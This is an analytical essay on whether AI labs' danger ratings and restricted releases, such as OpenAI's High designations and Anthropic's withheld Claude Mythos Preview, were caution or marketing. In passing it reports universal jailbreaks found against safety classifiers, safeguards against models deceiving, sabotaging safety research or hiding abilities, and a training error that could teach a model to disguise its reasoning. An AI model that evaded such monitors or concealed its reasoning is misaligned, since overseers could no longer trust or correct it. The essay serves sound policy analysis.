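If OpenAI had rated o3 High in April, its policy would have required it to delay the launch until its biological safeguards were good enough. By July it had a fast classifier that spotted conversations about biology, a slower model that judged whether an answer was dangerous, and staff who could ban users. The UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of Agent, and OpenAI had patched them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous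 ones, and about a third of the examples it flagged were harmless. The model was far from perfect, but an attacker would also have to get past Agent's own refusals and avoid a ban.

OpenAI has not said that it waited for the safeguards before using the label, but the timing is consistent with that. If it did wait, the label partly reflected its progress on safeguards. That would count against the view that the label was advertising, because OpenAI would have passed up a dramatic announcement in April. It would also complicate the view that the label was a precaution, because o3 could do most of what Agent could and had been on sale for three months.

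### Headlines and defenders

OpenAI put its caveat in the sentence after the designation, but not every report included it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, covered the launch under a headline that presented the danger as a fact, and explained further down that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) wrote that the model "might" raise the risk, but did not mention the lack of definitive evidence. It also gave designing a virus as an example, although the High threshold concerns known threats. Axios had been more careful in June, explaining that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of bioweapon.

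Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media. He wrote that "the risk is very real" and that models no longer offered only what a search engine could find. He could not say for sure that Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. Barak acknowledged his uncertainty, unlike Anthropic's Jan Leike when he called Opus 4 "so strong" that it needed extra protection. Barak's argument does not depend on Agent being better than o3. But if the risk had become real since 2024, as he suggested, some of it presumably applied to o3 as well.

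The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a favourable assessment by Teran, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence of risk and for publishing so much detail. Teran also wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet the researchers it planned to give fuller access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user.

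Teran opens the same assessment by calling Agent "a significant leap forward in artificial intelligence capabilities". He may have been thinking of its ability to act on a user's behalf, because the biological results show no leap. Still, a specialist who saw the designation as caution introduced it by praising the model's power, which was good publicity for OpenAI.

### Google's quieter alert

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after the launch of Agent, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to its AI Ultra subscribers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model showed enough knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach the company's alert threshold. Google needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had also reached the higher Critical Capability Level, and added safeguards as a precaution.

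Google was therefore in much the same position as OpenAI, but it handled the publicity very differently. Its launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), claims "state-of-the-art performance" in a heading. The post has one general sentence about frontier safety evaluations and planned safeguards but doesn't mention the alert, which readers had to open the model card to find.

Google had better material for an alarming launch than OpenAI did. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also beat Google's earlier models on every outside biology and chemistry benchmark in the card. The press could have made more of this too. Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users* led with availability. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early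 warning risks* reported the alert but described it as crossing "a critical threshold", confusing it with the more serious level above it.

OpenAI and Google expressed similar doubts two weeks apart, but OpenAI did so more prominently. Google apparently did not think a weapons alert would sell subscriptions. However, it could pay for AI out of its other businesses, so it may have had less need than OpenAI to excite investors.

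### From news to routine

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and treated it as High in biology on even weaker grounds. It again had no definitive evidence, and it wrote in the model's system card that it was applying the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, possibly stronger versions. SecureBio's results show that the rating had little to do with the scores. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

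| Model | Virology, text only | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (below High) | 44.8 | 58.3 | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 46.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | 45.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 37.4 |
| Human experts | No figure | 30.8 | 32.4 | No figure |

A reader could not tell from these numbers which of OpenAI's two models had the High designation. o3, which did not have it, scored higher on two of the four tests. On the full virology test, which includes images, o3 scored 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts.

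OpenAI's wording soon became formulaic. In November 2025 the company introduced the biological rating of its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with "Like other recent models". In 2026 it gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the same High rating as GPT-5.5, although Rosalind scored 63.2% to GPT-5.5's 55.8% on a test based on real laboratory protocols. Other developers were reaching similar conclusions, which made such a rating even less useful as a sign of who was ahead. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's main developments that multiple companies had added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

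### The first High for cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI had chosen three tests as early indicators, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the preset mark on all three.

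| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Same score | Same score |
| Known flaws in real web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on 15 simulated networks | 8 solved (53%) | 12 solved (80%) |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

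Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last three tests and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not rated High for cybersecurity, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three, though Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's most realistic multi-stage scenarios.

The evidence was still better than it had been for Agent. The improvement on the simulated networks was large, and in one of them the model worked out unaided how to break into a server that earlier models could attack only when given the key memory addresses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software. But OpenAI itself said that a High rating required more than passing all three tests, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

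A cybersecurity designation also makes better advertising than a biological one. Customers who want software may take skill at breaking programs as a sign of skill at writing them, whereas knowledge of anthrax is no use to someone who wants help with slides. Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which sounds like a finding and omits the caveat in the system card. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, put the coding lead and the "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" in one headline. The headline of Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* also called the model the first AI model with "high capability" risk, which implies an industry-wide scale, although the scale is OpenAI's own.

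The designation cost OpenAI revenue, though the company did not say how much. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model from the first day, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, the service other companies use to build a model into their products and run it at scale. It also asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity, and offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence.

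In the same system card, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in biology. Goldman discusses the cyber rating at length but never mentions the biological one, although a High rating in biology had made headlines less than seven months before. One article is weak evidence, but it suggests that reporters were more interested in the first use of a label than in the danger it described. OpenAI kept rating its models High in biology after the rating had stopped attracting attention, which fits caution, or at least habit, better than advertising. A company that wanted headlines would need a new kind of danger or a higher level. OpenAI did announce a new kind in February 2026 and a higher level that September, when it rated Astra Critical. A sceptic could see those announcements as advertising, but a company whose models kept improving would have had to make them too.

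### The dispute over the required safeguards

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards that a High rating requires. The group said the missing safeguards were those meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that fines could run into millions of dollars.

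OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes, provided it does not break the plan or lie about it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

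Whatever the framework's wording meant, OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy while admitting that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. The system card also cites signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the simulated networks as part of the case for the High rating. OpenAI could answer that its Safety Advisory Group agreed with the judgement, and that finishing an exercise on a simulated network is very different from running a secret campaign inside a company. It was also monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the event, which by its own account would not protect adequately against the risks of internal deployment.

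The safeguards OpenAI did install had weaknesses. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking its main cyber monitor found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI said it would fix the testers' jailbreaks, but decided they were no reason to delay the launch because it had other layers of defence.

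The dispute shows that a designation can now be a legal liability, which makes it a risky form of advertising. But a company can reduce that risk by reading its obligations narrowly after the announcement. Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard a week before first applying it. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of the launch, although it could easily have clarified the framework earlier. There is no evidence that either company did so to get publicity with less legal risk, and a deadline is the likelier explanation for both.

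### Designations that came late or not at all

Developers were often not eager to designate models High or quick to publish, which is evidence against the idea that danger sells. OpenAI could have found an excuse to designate three models High but did not. It left o3 undesignated in biology, although the model beat human experts on several tests. In November 2025, it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that a model would reach High soon. It then left GPT-5.2-Codex undesignated in cybersecurity because the model was not quite consistent enough.

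Google's conduct in the spring of 2025 is even harder to explain as advertising. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a week after a spokesperson had said one was "forthcoming". According to the later card for Deep Think, Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google may have discovered this only in a later version. Either way, it did not hurry to publish the document that would contain such a warning, and critics accused it of breaking its promises on safety. OpenAI had also released Deep Research weeks before publishing its system card.

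Some developers take precautions without rating the danger. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes instructions for the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm, with particular emphasis on weapons. This rule applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold, so a model without a designation may still have safeguards.

The delays and omissions are easier to understand if most developers see a designation as a burden, with publicity as an offsetting benefit that some value more than others. Someone who sees the designations as advertising could argue that companies ration their warnings because people would soon tire of a label on every model. That fits o3, but not the routine biological ratings that followed GPT-5. It also doesn't explain why Google's launch post left out a new and alarming fact about its best model when it was asking readers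 to subscribe.

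## Claude Mythos Preview, announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but withheld it from general sale. In tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic feared what attackers might do with it, so it limited access to about fifty organisations, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

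Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4 the day it designated the model, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent, so neither company gave up much. Anthropic seemed to give up a great deal by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The company also got far more attention, and within two weeks Sam Altman of OpenAI was calling the announcement marketing.

### What Anthropic published and who got access

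The system card runs to more than 240 pages and describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally. The company had begun to worry during training and, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

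Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists who else could use the model. The named partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to scan their own systems and open-source code, and fix any flaws they found before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

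Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). If shared equally, the credits would come to about $2 million for each organisation, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. Anthropic valued the credits at its own list prices, so providing them presumably cost it less than $100 million.

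Parts of the announcement read like an ordinary product launch. It included partners' early impressions of the model and claimed "the highest scores of any model yet developed" on several coding tests. Almost nobody could buy Mythos Preview, and those who had it could not use it for ordinary programming, so the scores did little for customers beyond improving their opinion of Anthropic. But the scores had some value as a warning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the danger had come from general improvement, not special training in hacking. If so, any company that made its models better at coding would soon face the same problem.

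### A choice the scaling policy did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low for the dangers the policy does cover. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use Mythos Preview, although it was quite uncertain about that. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

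Anthropic could say that its own rule left it little choice with Opus 4 once the tests were inconclusive. It had no such rule for Mythos Preview, so its decision to withhold that model is better evidence about its motives, though it is consistent with both caution and advertising. A company that only wanted to comply with its policy would have sold the model, so withholding it suggests real concern. But a company that wanted attention was also free to choose the most dramatic option.

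Anthropic could have withheld the model without announcing it right away, by giving it to fifty organisations under a confidentiality agreement and telling the public in the summer. The secret would probably not have lasted, since a draft blog post about Mythos had already leaked. There was also a safety reason to announce it, because organisations outside the project needed to know to patch their software faster. That reason justifies publishing advice to defenders and an honest account of the flaws, but not coding scores.

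People on AI safety forums argued about the footnote. One complaint in the discussion under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier, what do I think?* was that the scaling policy had "failed to gate this release". A commenter answered that Anthropic might only mean that the model posed one specific threat, which a limited release could handle. Both may be right. The policy had a gap, and Anthropic filled it with its own judgement, which led to caution in this case. But Anthropic also hadn't written down a test for when the danger would be over, so outsiders could not check whether it ended the restriction for safety or business reasons.

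Some readers were also suspicious of the dates. Anthropic had published the third version of its policy on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. Participants in *joanv's Shortform* wondered whether internal use would have violated the previous version. One doubted that the timing was a trick, since a company trying to keep the model out of that day's risk report would have waited until the 25th.

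### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Altman made his remark on the Core Memory podcast, in the episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), released on 21 April. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He granted that some safety concerns were legitimate. He then compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb, says it is about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if it picks you as a customer.

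Altman was right that Anthropic chose its customers. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use, so he was wrong, at least initially, about who was paying. His comparison also works only if the bomb is real, because nobody would pay for shelter from a fake one. He was therefore accusing Anthropic of exploiting a danger rather than inventing one.

Altman was also a competitor, and he was repeating a company line. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* had reported the week before on a memo to staff from Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, who was in charge of sales. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that an elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, replied that its leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Altman himself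 has warned about AI in much stronger terms, and in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what the model could do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that error rates were missing. In earlier comments on Anthropic's weakened scaling policy, she had accused the company of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

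The security writer Davi Ottenheimer made the same complaint about error rates in more detail. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on his blog flyingpenguin, points out that Anthropic claimed in its announcement to have found "thousands" of serious flaws but gave no count of them in the system card's cybersecurity section. Nor did it give a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. The omission matters because a program that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them imaginary, mostly wastes the time of the people who check them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands rested on only 198 manual reviews.

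Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, and it published cryptographic fingerprints of some so that it could later prove it had known about them. But publishing an error rate wouldn't have helped attackers, so secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic left it out. A company that expected sceptical readers should have included it. Anthropic later provided figures. According to Ottenheimer's summary of a Glasswing update, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, people had checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical, and 90.6% of the checked ones were real. If the checked flaws were typical, the original claim looks broadly right.

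Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the model was a modest step forward. He noted that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 previously unknown flaws found by Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone outside can verify them.

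The point about Opus 4.6 deserves an answer from anyone who defends the decision, because Anthropic had put that model on general sale. If a model that found 500 flaws was safe enough to sell, it isn't obvious why one that found thousands was not. Presumably Anthropic would say that Mythos Preview was much better at turning a flaw into a working attack, and that defenders can cope with a few new flaws at a time more easily than with many at once. Newport also mistook one experiment for two, as a reader pointed out, when he cited evidence that small, cheap models had found the same flaws. The researchers had given each model the faulty piece of code, often with hints.

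Two security experts took a more moderate view in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", but agreed that defenders should take the model seriously. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Both pointed out that security firms and the executives who run corporate security, like Anthropic, stand to gain from alarm. Martin added that organisations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity". Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products.

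The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, had mixed views of the decision. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he cited Khlaaf and guessed that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic made out, but he also credited the company with "some admirable restraint". A friend who read his draft told him that it was "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering", so the public needs government oversight. Marcus agreed about oversight, saying he didn't want people's safety to depend on the character of individual chief executives, whichever way this case turned out.

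Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives from the announcement alone, but his friend goes a little too far in calling it "impossible". The rival explanations predict different decisions about whom the company would give access, what it would let them do, and when it would lift the restrictions.

### Was the model ready to sell?

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that Anthropic was publishing claims without the model because the model "is not actually ready for release yet", and that Anthropic wanted excitement before its share offering. This is unlikely if "ready" means working, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks and partners for several. Anthropic had also set a price and was offering the model to participants through three outside cloud services as well as its own.

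A commenter on the post doubted the theory for other reasons. Companies don't often sell a product to businesses by saying it may be extremely dangerous, the commenter argued, or by publishing long documents that admit errors outsiders would have struggled to find, such as accidentally training the model in a way that could teach it to disguise its reasoning. The second point is stronger, because the danger may well have impressed customers, but it is hard to see how admitting the training error would have won any of them over.

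"Ready" could also mean cheap enough to run, and the sceptics have much better evidence for this reading. Before the launch, The Information quoted the draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public. The draft described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, and said the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The same report said Anthropic's services were becoming less reliable because its servers could not keep up with demand. Dresser's memo called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep".

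By May the theory had spread. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, a Bloomberg column, reported that sceptics were asking whether Anthropic had limited Mythos because it "simply couldn't handle the additional demand". Anthropic answered that it had acted purely for safety. The word "purely" is hard to accept because Anthropic's own leaked draft had named cost as an obstacle to general release. Safety was not necessarily a pretext, though, since Anthropic could have had two sufficient reasons for the decision and preferred to talk about the nobler one.

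A shortage of computing capacity also fails to explain some of what Anthropic did. Companies short of capacity usually raise prices, limit each customer's usage, or start a waiting list, and they have no reason to care what customers use the product for. But Anthropic let its partners use the model only for cybersecurity, which turned away banks and software firms that would probably have paid $125 per million tokens for ordinary programming. It also gave scarce computing time to maintainers of free software at no charge.

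The shortage does change how much the decision to withhold Mythos Preview cost Anthropic. If the company's servers were already full, every hour of running Mythos Preview would have displaced an hour of another Claude model that customers were paying for. Anthropic would then have lost only the difference between what the two models would have earned.

### Large customers and the share offering

Another suspicion is that Project Glasswing was a private sale to rich companies. Some facts are consistent with this. The partners included several of the world's largest companies, they would start paying when their credits ran out, and a security team that had built its routines around Mythos Preview would be reluctant to switch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their cloud services and take a share of the revenue.

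But the choice of partners also makes sense for defence, because those companies maintain the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that everyone else depends on. The Linux Foundation and the open-source maintainers were not lucrative customers. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October it replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. Anthropic roughly followed the policy that did best in Landolt and colleagues' game, which was to give defenders access first and widen it later.

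Google's presence on the list counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was weak. Google competes with Anthropic in AI and had no wish to make a rival look good, and its engineers could see within days whether the model found real flaws. If Anthropic had been bluffing about the model, it would have been foolish to give Google access. But a strong model is also easier to advertise.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering share offerings in 2026, and a frightening model that few people can use could help attract investors. But Anthropic already had strong revenue growth to show them. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April, overtaking the $25 billion that OpenAI had last reported. The prospect of an offering is also a poor guide to whether a company will withhold a model. OpenAI had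 the same incentive that April, but Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* describes it as taking "the opposite approach" by opening a security model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers.

### How much Anthropic gave up

Defenders of the decision point to the sales Anthropic lost. The podcaster Rob Wiblin wrote that the company had a model that would likely push its annualised revenue "into the hundreds of billions", and had decided that releasing it was not worth the risk. Ingram reported in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, admired the decision. Ball thought the public was lucky that a model like this had first appeared at a company like Anthropic.

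*Against credulous AI hype* quotes Wiblin's estimate and objects that he did not explain where it came from, saying it reads "like pure marketing for potential investors". It also argues that revenue is a poor measure of a model's worth because AI companies subsidise their customers' use so heavily. The first objection seems right. Even $200 billion would have been nearly seven times what Anthropic was earning, and a company already short of server capacity could not have grown that much in a few months, however good the model was.

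Even if general release had added only $10 billion to annualised revenue, the nine weeks before Anthropic sold a model of this class to the public would have cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, 17 times the list value of the Glasswing credits. The true figure depends on Anthropic's spare capacity, which only the company knows, and some customers no doubt waited and bought in June.

The delay also hurt Anthropic in a more obvious way, by letting a competitor reach the market first with a comparable model when being ahead is worth a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and sold it to anyone. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that in security testing it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. Anthropic probably didn't expect to lose its lead so quickly,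 but it can't have expected to keep it for long, because it had predicted in its own announcement that such abilities would soon spread to others.

### OpenAI restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 7 May, 16 days after the podcast, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber and limited it to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that this policy differed from Anthropic's, although Altman seemed to be doing what he had mocked Anthropic for.

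| Who | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | No access to Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |
| Verified security workers | Access only through a selected organisation | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, on application |
| Defenders of critical systems | Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity only | GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least |

Anthropic restricted a capability, whereas OpenAI restricted access to a model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" over GPT-5.5, and that it had mainly trained the model to be more permissive. In its example, a user asked to test an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even for verified defenders, and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test system. Even the most trusted users could not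 get help with stealing passwords or writing malware.

Altman had complained about a small group keeping AI to itself, and OpenAI's public release of the underlying model was consistent with that complaint. But his joke about a shelter for hand-picked customers applies fairly well to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to organisations it had chosen, in an announcement that included praise from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk.

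OpenAI probably did not restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber because it thought Anthropic's marketing had worked and wanted some of the same prestige. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the model would not beat the ordinary one on every test and advised most security teams to use the ordinary one. A company trying to copy the mystique of Mythos would have played up the restricted model instead. OpenAI also did not get the idea from Anthropic in April, since it had been vetting security users since February, when it delayed full access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

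More likely, both companies had a similar problem. A model that will attack a live system on request is dangerous in the wrong hands whoever makes it, and OpenAI, which had just ridiculed restrictions, still found that it needed some. That supports the view that danger warnings about cyber models in general reflect caution rather than advertising. Marcus had predicted that OpenAI might well not show Anthropic's restraint, and he was partly wrong. Government pressure may have contributed, since OpenAI had consulted national security officials and Axios reported that the White House was discussing new rules for model releases.

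OpenAI's policy gives Anthropic less support on whether it had to withhold the whole model. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI thought safeguards made a model of that strength safe to sell. Either OpenAI took a risk that Anthropic had declined, or Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview earlier with similar safeguards. Anthropic's defence is that it did not yet have those safeguards. It had said in April that it would first test new ones on a less dangerous Opus model.

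Restricted models soon became part of the ordinary competition over benchmark scores, even though the public could not use them. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview but wanted eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. On 9 June, it released one such model, Claude Fable 5, for sale to the public with safeguards, and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) attributed the continued restriction to cybersecurity concerns.

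When a request to Fable 5 triggered the safeguards, Anthropic passed it to a weaker Opus model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable 5 alone, by Anthropic's early count. Users had previously complained that Claude's filters blocked harmless requests, and Dianne Penn of Anthropic conceded that this might happen again at first. Customers who pay for the strongest model have reason to be annoyed when they get a weaker one, so the safeguards lost Anthropic some goodwill.

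Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said in the leaked draft that it needed to make Mythos much more efficient before a general release, and in the April announcement that it needed better safeguards. It apparently had both by June, so the release date cannot show which it had been waiting for.

The split between the two models is more informative. Once Anthropic could serve Fable 5 to the public, a shortage of computers no longer explained why it kept Mythos 5, which had the same price, from most customers. Anthropic restricted the version that vetted defenders needed for dangerous work, as a cautious company would. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models later that month.

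## Whether Mythos Preview was as capable as claimed

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model far better than earlier ones at finding unknown software flaws and turning them into attacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, presented the evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day of the announcement. They could describe few of the flaws the model had found because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. Outsiders therefore had to test the claim in other ways.

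The claim covers two skills, finding flaws in software and building exploits for them. A flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake, and building one is often much harder than finding the flaw because modern software has several layers of protection. Many tests of AI models instead measure general hacking skill, such as solving security puzzles or moving through a company's network after getting in. Critics of the announcement mostly tested flaw-finding or cited the general tests, while defenders pointed to exploits, so in much of the argument the two sides were discussing different skills.

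### What Anthropic measured

The most striking difference Anthropic reported between Mythos Preview and its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes they caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

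The difference was smaller at the two mildest levels, which come closer to measuring discovery. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at these levels, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a stranger crash a machine over the network. That search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Anthropic did not say what Opus 4.6 would have found for the same money.

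A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Its researchers were most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called this ability a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

### Small models and two showcased flaws

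The security company AISLE challenged the announcement within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, described giving eight cheap models the code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the first, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. Only one fully recovered the second, a much subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the tools and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

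But Fort's models did not have to search for the mistake, because he gave them the one function that contained it and explained how that function fitted into the program. He later called this "leading context". The models also tended to report flaws that did not exist. When he gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, three reported a vulnerability every time and only one was right every time. Fort published this result himself after a reader raised the problem, and he said clearly that none of the models had built a working exploit.

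Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave the models it tested less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes tests in which five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had eight tries.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
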